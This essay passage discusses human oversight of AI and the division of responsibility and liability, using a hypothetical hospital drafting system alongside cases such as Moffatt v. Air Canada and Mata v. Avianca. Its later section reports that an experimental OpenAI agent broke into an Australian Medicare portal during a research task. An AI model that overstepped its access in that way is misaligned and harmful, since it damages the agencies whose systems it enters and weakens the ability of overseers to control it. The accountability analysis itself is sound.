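- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

These deadlines are maximums, and the provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely causal link sooner. They run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so slow detection doesn't breach them, although it may breach the duty to monitor.

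The provider then has to investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who find a dangerous prompt will want to edit it at once, so they should save the faulty version and its logs first.

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Device law has its own rules for reporting injuries to patients, so if the hospital's system is a medical device, a wrong dose would be reported under those rules.

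### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies whether or not the system is high-risk. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data. Most of the hospital's replies aren't decisions of this kind, but an automatic refusal of an appointment for suspected cancer could be.

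An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. It refused to give details and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could go unprotected, because the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated and the agency would deny having made a decision.

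The Court gave no figure for "strongly". How often lenders follow the score can't settle how strongly they rely on it, because a careful lender would usually agree with an accurate score. A more informative test would be whether lenders ever depart from the score when the applicant's file contradicts it.

European data protection authorities similarly say in their guidance on Article 22 that human involvement must be more than a token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court wasn't convinced that their role was much more than symbolic. By that standard, a nurse who confirms the refusal of an appointment without opening the patient's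 record may not count as sufficient human involvement, even though she has the power to overturn the refusal.

The Omnibus was part of a wider package that would also amend the GDPR. White & Case reported that those amendments were still under negotiation when the Omnibus entered into force.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law requiring human oversight of AI. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists automation bias and over-reliance among the risks of generative AI and suggests ways to manage them, but it is voluntary.

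Binding rules come mostly from the states, and one from California closely fits the hospital's situation. Under a 2024 law, a health facility that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. The facility can leave out the disclaimer if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for the review. If the hospital were in California and its nurses read every draft but caught only 30% of the flawed ones, it could send 140 flawed replies a day without a disclaimer.

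California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, approved in 2025, are more demanding. They cover significant decisions by businesses in areas such as employment and housing. A business is exempt only if the human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. European data protection authorities set similar conditions.

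### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. They assume that people can recognise a system's errors and override it at the right moments, but the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. By making flawed systems look acceptable, the policies lead governments to adopt algorithms that they should have rejected or repaired. When something goes wrong, the person who was supposed to be overseeing the system is easy to blame.

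This could happen at the hospital. If nurses read everything and catch 30% of the flaws, they reduce flawed replies from 200 a day to 140. But if managers approved the system only because "a nurse checks every draft", the promise of review has led to 140 flawed replies a day that the system would otherwise not have sent. Nurses who write replies themselves also make mistakes, so the net harm could be smaller, or there could even be a net benefit. Green's point holds best where an organisation hasn't measured either error rate. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that many people stop worrying about AI once they hear that a human looks over it.

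Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using any algorithm for the decision in question and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review and reject this justification. A private hospital has no such democratic process, but it could test its review procedure before release and publish the result. The drawback is delay, which can harm patients if the current service is poor.

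Other researchers accept much of the criticism but think better design can address it. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies have long dealt with the same problem in officials by requiring them to give reasons, limiting their terms and having groups make important decisions. Laux would apply similar principles to AI oversight. At the hospital, nurses could rotate out of review work, and two clinicians could settle disputed drafts together. The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how many more errors such a hospital would catch.

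Gaube and colleagues also accept that oversight is sometimes beyond what people can do, and that bad design can leave them responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. They propose, in part, sharing the work so that nobody has to catch everything. Suppose 80 of the hospital's 200 daily flawed replies come from one recurring dosing mistake. If the clinical safety lead spots the pattern and has the prompt corrected, 120 remain. Nurses who catch 30% of those miss 84, instead of 140 without the correction. Sharing only helps if each person knows their part, as the framework's hiring case showed. They also warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents.

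These replies make a good case that oversight can work better than it usually does. But they don't justify a rule that requires oversight without checking whether it works, which is mainly what Green criticizes. All three positions hold the institution more responsible than the individual reviewer, and Green seems right that the institution should produce its evidence before it relies on the reviewer.

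### What would count as proof?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button, whether reviewers have had training and whether they can override a draft. This is cheap and would reveal a missing stop button, but a hospital could pass even if its nurses miss 70% of errors.

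Article 14 doesn't put a number on "effectively", so it doesn't give an experiment a target to test against. Suppose the hospital and its regulator agree that reviewers must catch at least half of the flawed drafts. In a trial with 100 planted errors during normal shifts, reviewers would have to catch at least 59 to show with 95% confidence that they meet this target.

A good catch rate isn't sufficient proof. A nurse could correct every misspelt name and miss every dangerous dose, so the hospital should set a separate target for serious errors. It should also check that reviewers don't make good drafts worse and that corrections take effect before the patient reads the reply. The trial should be repeated after any major change. A small clinic could struggle to pay for this, but a provider could run the same test with many of its customers and pool the results.

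The hospital already has a record that is much easier to produce, the log of what nurses approved. Suppose the log shows that they approved 98% of a day's 10,000 drafts unchanged and edited the other 2%. If 200 of the drafts were flawed, the nurses could have corrected exactly those 200, or they could have changed a word in every fiftieth draft without reading any of them, which would touch only about four of the flawed ones. The hospital can't tell which happened unless somebody knows which drafts were flawed.

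## Who is responsible when people and systems produce a result together?

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the system drafts a reply telling a patient on a blood thinner that she can take ibuprofen. A physician with 30 seconds per draft approves it, and a week later the patient has internal bleeding. The provider of the language model, the supplier that built the drafting software on it, the hospital and the physician all had a part in the reply. The software never passes the patient's medication list to the model, and the physician can see the list only by opening a second screen.

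People who ask who is responsible may be asking any of four questions:

- Who caused the harm? All four did, in the sense that the patient would probably not have taken ibuprofen if any one of them had acted differently.
- Who is to blame? This depends on who did something wrong without a good excuse.
- Who has to answer for it? Somebody owes the patient an explanation, an apology and some assurance that the next patient will be safer.
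- Who has to pay? Somebody has to cover her treatment and lost earnings, and the law can send that bill to a party that did nothing wrong.

One party is often at fault for a harm while another has to pay or answer for it. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong, and a new hospital director may have to answer for an error made before she took the job. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968).

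### Knowledge and control

People are usually to blame for a harm only if they knew or should have known about the risk (knowledge) and could have prevented the harm by acting differently (control). The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who treated compulsion and ignorance as excuses. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who had a duty and a chance to find out. The table applies the two conditions to the draft, using invented facts.

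| Party | What it knew or should have known | What it could have done | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Its model sometimes gives unsafe advice about medicines | Train the model to ask what else a patient takes | Little, unless it promoted the model for this use |
| Software supplier | Its product leaves out the medication list | Connect the list, or show it next to the draft | Substantial |
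| Hospital | Its reviewers catch only 30% of planted errors | Allow more time, or insist on a better product | Substantial |
| Physician | Ibuprofen is dangerous with blood thinners | Open the second screen and fall behind schedule | Some |

Small changes in the facts would change how blame is divided. If the supplier had warned the hospital in writing that the model had no access to prescriptions, and the hospital had bought the product anyway, most of the supplier's share would pass to the hospital. If the physician had approved the draft in two seconds, her share would grow.

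### Is there a responsibility gap?

Makers and operators have traditionally answered for their machines because they could predict and control them. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine this way of assigning blame, because they can act on rules that no person wrote and that their makers can't foresee. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible for a harm.

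His argument is weaker for the ibuprofen draft than it may seem. Nobody could have predicted that sentence, but the hospital can predict from its audits that about 200 drafts a day will be flawed, and the supplier knows what information its product lacks. Someone who runs a process with a known failure rate can be at fault for accepting that rate. A bottling plant that skips its inspections is at fault when a bottle bursts, even though nobody could have predicted which one would.

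A responsibility gap is more plausible for failures that nobody had reason to imagine. If a well-designed system passes 30,000 tests and then makes a bizarre error that a careful reviewer misses, perhaps nobody is to blame. But perhaps nobody is to blame for a freak side effect of a medicine either, and the patient can still be owed an explanation and compensation.

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of responsibility gap from earlier philosophical work: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm beforehand. It also discusses a "proxy gap", which occurs when a generative system acts on behalf of someone who has limited understanding and control of what it does. The ibuprofen reply fits this well, since it goes out under the physician's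 name and the patient probably believes that the physician wrote it.

Mao and colleagues propose closing such gaps while engineers are still designing the software. For each system behavior and human role, analysts write down where responsibility could become unclear and what the software must do about it. In the hospital, the software might have to show the patient's other medicines to anyone who approves advice about a medicine. Experts rated the resulting documents higher than those from a standard method on six of seven measures. Most participants were students, and nobody has validated the method in a real industrial project, so it is unclear whether the method would prevent disputes over blame.

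### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people often blame an accident on the operator closest to it, who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact. Elish argues that the operator similarly protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators did not realise that a valve had stuck open, partly because a light on their panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the early blame still fell on the operators. The physician is in a similar position if the hospital's log records her name and when she approved, but not the second screen.

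To guard against this, accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test, asking whether another qualified person in the same position would probably have done the same. Each planted error in Biro's study was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, so by this test a single miss is better explained by the task than by the physician.

The substitution test can excuse too much, because a careless habit doesn't become acceptable when everyone shares it. The physician did have some control, because she could have told the hospital that 30 seconds wasn't enough. Elish's cases show that operators can take more than their share of the blame, but the cases were chosen to show this and don't establish how often it happens.

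### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give two conditions that must hold for people to be in control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that its outcomes be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

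The drafting system fails the tracking condition. The blood thinner is a decisive reason not to recommend ibuprofen, and the model can't respond to it without the medication list. Connecting the model to the list would fix this but adding reviewers wouldn't, so the tracking condition helps identify the right repair.

Whether the system meets the tracing condition depends on who knew about the missing list. The physician may have assumed that the model could see it. If the hospital's clinical safety lead knew that the model couldn't, understood the danger and accepted responsibility for using the product, the outcome traces back to the lead. If only a programmer at the supplier knew, and thought safety was the hospital's concern, the outcome traces back to nobody.

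The two conditions are more useful for identifying a bad arrangement than for dividing blame. Both are matters of degree, with no threshold for when they are met. They also don't settle whose reasons the system should track when the hospital wants quick replies and patients need careful ones. An organisation could appoint a "responsible person" and brief them, which would appear to meet the tracing condition but leave that person as another crumple zone.

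### Do existing practices already cover the gap?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice in which people judge character, demand reasons, and impose sanctions or ask for repair. If one of these makes little sense in a case, others may still work. People can even direct some of them at the system itself, for example by correcting or restricting it.

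This describes much of what would happen after the bleeding, and none of it requires a new theory of machine responsibility. The patient would complain, the hospital would explain and apologise, an insurer would pay, and engineers would connect the medication list.

But a patient may want more than repair. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher points out that people who suffer harm often want to find a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and there may not be one when a machine is involved. Correcting a prompt won't satisfy that wish. Danaher worries that people will then punish someone who doesn't deserve it, who in this case could be the physician.

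Tigard seems right about most of the hospital's flawed drafts, because people can be held responsible for known error rates and missing data. His reply is less helpful when the practices exist but don't work. A patient can demand reasons from the hospital, but will not get good ones if the supplier keeps its design confidential and nobody saved the log.

### What courts and clients have decided

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, as another page on its website explained. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took it to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

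In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

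The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so the decision doesn't make companies liable for every chatbot error. It leaves open whether a company with a good testing record would be liable. Air Canada hadn't explained how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot's supplier wasn't part of the case. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, so the case offers little guidance on dividing responsibility between the hospital and its physician.

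Cases about lawyers involve a person who approved the text. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer did the research, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for failing to check the citations and for standing by them after the court questioned whether the decisions existed.

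Later decisions kept this rule and often imposed harsher consequences. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines weren't deterring lawyers enough. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but did not sanction their firm because it had taken reasonable precautions. In February 2026, a federal appeals court fined another lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and said that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse.

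Some courts also look beyond the person who signed. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London warned that guidance alone isn't enough, and that the heads of firms and chambers must take practical measures to ensure lawyers follow it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 but refused to compensate the opposing lawyers, who hadn't noticed the false citations either.

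These cases mostly leave open what happens to a lawyer who checks carefully and still misses something, and they don't decide whether the companies that make the tools are liable. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI won a defamation suit brought by a radio host after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The Georgia court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors and to the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the claim. A patient who believes a reply from her own hospital is in a very different position.

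Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the Australian government on the system that penalises jobseekers, under a contract worth about A$440,000. In 2025 an academic noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The matter never went to court, but Deloitte published a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a generative AI system and agreed to refund the final instalment. The government department said the recommendations still stood.

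The refund shows that a client can recover some of its money without proving who made the mistake. It sets no legal standard, and it doesn't establish whether the tool or a person invented the references, or how much value a report loses for the client when its sources are unreliable but its conclusions might be right.

### Liability rules

A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her injury. A court would compare the physician with other competent physicians. The hospital can be negligent in its own right, for instance by setting an unrealistic schedule. It would normally also have to pay for negligence by a physician it employs.

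The American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Assume that the missing medication list causes 20 injuries a year across the network, at an average cost of £20,000. The expected harm, P × L, is then £400,000 a year. Suppose the supplier could connect the list for £100,000 a year. By Hand's test, it was negligent not to.

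The physicians could also have prevented these injuries. If a fifth of the 10,000 daily messages are about medicines, and opening the second screen takes 30 seconds, checking those 2,000 drafts would take about 17 hours a day. At £60 an hour, that is £1,000 a day, or £365,000 a year. This is slightly less than £400,000, so the physicians may also have been negligent. Opening the screen for all 10,000 drafts would cost £1.8 million a year, which nobody could reasonably expect. Courts rarely do these calculations explicitly, and professional standards usually matter more in medical cases.

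Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, and it applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

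Several of its rules would help the patient. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the product is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that looks likely. The manufacturer stays liable for defects that its later updates introduce, and it can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the physician should have caught the error.

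The patient might still lose, because the Directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong health advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper's column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. A software supplier could argue that its draft was also only advice. The patient would reply that the software itself was defective, because it wrote about medicines without checking her list. Her argument seems stronger, because the software wrote the advice specifically for her, but courts haven't yet decided the question for generated text.

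The Directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Neither Moffatt, who wanted to recover the price of his ticket, nor Deloitte's client could have used it.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who sues the hospital for negligence therefore depends on national law, which varies between member states.

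Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury, that the injury wasn't foreseeable or that someone else shares the fault. If the hospital were in California, the supplier couldn't use the model's autonomy as a defence, but it could still argue that the physician was at fault.

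### Contracts and insurance

The party that a court orders to pay may not bear the cost in the end. Suppose the patient's injury costs £200,000 and the hospital pays her. The hospital's contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees, which are £60,000. The supplier's contract with the model provider limits the provider's liability to £10,000. The hospital's insurance covers whatever the hospital can't recover, apart from the first £20,000. All these figures are assumed.

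| Who bears the cost | Insurance covers AI | Insurance excludes AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | £20,000 | £140,000 |
| Hospital's insurer | £120,000 | £0 |
| Software supplier | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Model provider | £10,000 | £10,000 |

These shares depend far more on the contract than on blame. The supplier negotiated good terms, so it pays a quarter of the cost even if its design was the main fault. Under the new EU Directive, the patient could instead claim the full £200,000 from the supplier, since a contract between companies can't limit an injured person's rights.

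Exclusions of this kind are already available in the United States. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. A hospital or clinic should check its policy before it deploys a system, because a small clinic without cover might be unable to pay an injured patient.

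Neither contracts nor insurance can transfer everything. The physician may pay nothing towards the £200,000 and still face a disciplinary investigation.

### Admitting fault without bearing the cost

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The company has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

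OpenAI accepted that it had to answer for this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had delayed telling the agency because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned to give notice even with partial information.

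He was more guarded about blame for the intrusion itself, which he called accidental. But an accident can still result from negligence. OpenAI had run the model without the full safeguards of its public products. It has since replaced live internet access in these research environments with cached content, and says its current monitoring would have caught the activity. These changes suggest OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion, though they don't prove the company should have foreseen it in June.

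Under the Civil Liability Act in New South Wales, where Kwon testified, an apology generally doesn't count as an admission of fault or liability in a civil claim. Australia therefore can't treat "we are sorry" as an agreement to pay. The rule is meant to let people apologise without fear of being sued over it.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes working with Australia on how to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents as one way to "take accountability". The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that the company also offered dedicated support for the affected agencies and a task force. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that support for cyber defence would come as technical assistance and credits from an OpenAI fund. This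 help may be valuable, but it isn't compensation, and credits can cost the company that issues them less than their face value.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, also incurred costs. Tabled emails in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that its security staff spent days confirming the flaw and worked overnight. The responsible minister asked for the old portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Press accounts of the offers and of Kwon's testimony mention no repayment for any of this. OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day, but that money goes to reviewing its own models' past activity worldwide. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, which is sensible but would add to the victims' costs.

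OpenAI may not be held legally responsible either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that the company isn't expected to face consequences. It also reports that the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested the claim that the agent broke no law.

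OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for mandatory reporting and a regulator with the power to impose penalties. The review had recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also withheld the review's findings, so the public can't see how the reviewers judged OpenAI or the agency.

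One option under consideration is an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Australia has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors don't have to show that the company's managers knew about the bribe. If the AI offence followed this model, it would largely avoid Matthias's problem, because the company's guilt would depend on whether it took adequate precautions, not on whether anyone knew what the system would do.

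### Which records an investigator needs

The ibuprofen case would turn on evidence about people as well as about the model.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- |
| The message, the draft and the data the model received | Whether the model had the medication list |
| Versions of the model, prompt and filters | Which company's change introduced the fault |
| What the physician's screen showed, and for how long | Whether she had a fair chance to notice |
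| Her workload and targets that day | Whether the hospital made careful review unrealistic |
| Test results, earlier complaints and known defects | What the supplier and hospital knew beforehand |
| The final reply and what the patient did | Whether the draft caused the injury |

A log that records only the draft and the approval would suggest that the physician made a mistake, because it records nothing about anyone else. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a fuller record called decision–action lineage, an auditable chain that links the source data, recommendation, decision, action and effects, and includes every handoff between agents. Handoffs between companies matter just as much for the hospital, so its contracts should require the supplier and the provider to keep their parts of the chain.

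The model's own explanation, written after the event, is no substitute for these records, since it may not reflect how the draft came about.

The Medicare case shows that attribution is difficult when one party holds most of the evidence. OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. OpenAI's summaries also conflict. It told Services Australia in an email on 10 September that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or used the word "credentials" differently. An investigator would need the underlying logs to resolve the conflict.

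Sometimes the records don't exist. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the same hearing it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems in hundreds of millions of its own transcripts. But Anthropic couldn't say whether customers had used its models on those systems, and cited its "zero data retention" policy. Such policies protect customers' confidential data, and a hospital would want that protection too. If the provider deletes everything, the hospital has to keep its own copy.

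The new EU disclosure rules have a related weakness. A court can only order a manufacturer to hand over evidence it already has, so a company that never kept a log has less to disclose. The patient would then have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove.

### The cheapest preventer or the final approver?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. In the ibuprofen example, that is the supplier, which can prevent £400,000 of harm a year by spending £100,000 to connect the medication list. Making the supplier liable gives it a reason to do so, and the total saving is £300,000.

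If the law instead makes the final approver liable, and the hospital pays on the physicians' behalf, the supplier has no legal reason to change its product. The hospital could have physicians open the second screen for every message about medicines. After the cost of their time, this would save only £35,000 a year, even assuming they never skip the check or misread the list.

Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) suggests that the choice of who is liable might not matter if the parties can bargain easily. A liable hospital could pay the supplier £100,000 to connect the list. But a small hospital that buys a standard product may not have that option, and it may not know that the missing list causes the injuries. An individual physician is in an even worse position to bargain.

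Holding the final approver liable has advantages. The approver is easy to identify, so the patient doesn't have to investigate three companies. Accountability may also make reviewers more careful. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But the task was artificial, and holding a physician accountable doesn't give them more than 30 seconds for the review.

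Under both rules, the lawyer is usually responsible for invented citations. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute or two, and no one else can check the brief more easily before it reaches the court. The strict approach in *Mata* and later cases is therefore easy to defend. It is a poor model for the hospital, where the approver has to find an error by searching for information that the software could have displayed.

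Calabresi's rule has problems too. A court would have to estimate what each precaution would have cost, and every defendant would claim that another could have acted more cheaply. The victim may even be the one who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If the patient could have avoided the bleeding by reading the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet, she would bear the loss under a narrow calculation, even though she had asked her hospital and trusted the answer. Services Australia might likewise have fixed the vulnerability in its old portal for very little, but that wouldn't make it fair to make the agency pay for OpenAI's intrusion.

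A reasonable compromise is to let the patient claim compensation from the hospital, which she can easily identify, and let the hospital recover the money from whoever could have prevented the injury most cheaply. This works only if contracts don't cap the recovery far below the cost of the harm and the records show what went wrong. The physician would still be responsible for what she could realistically have avoided, such as approving the draft in two seconds when she had thirty.
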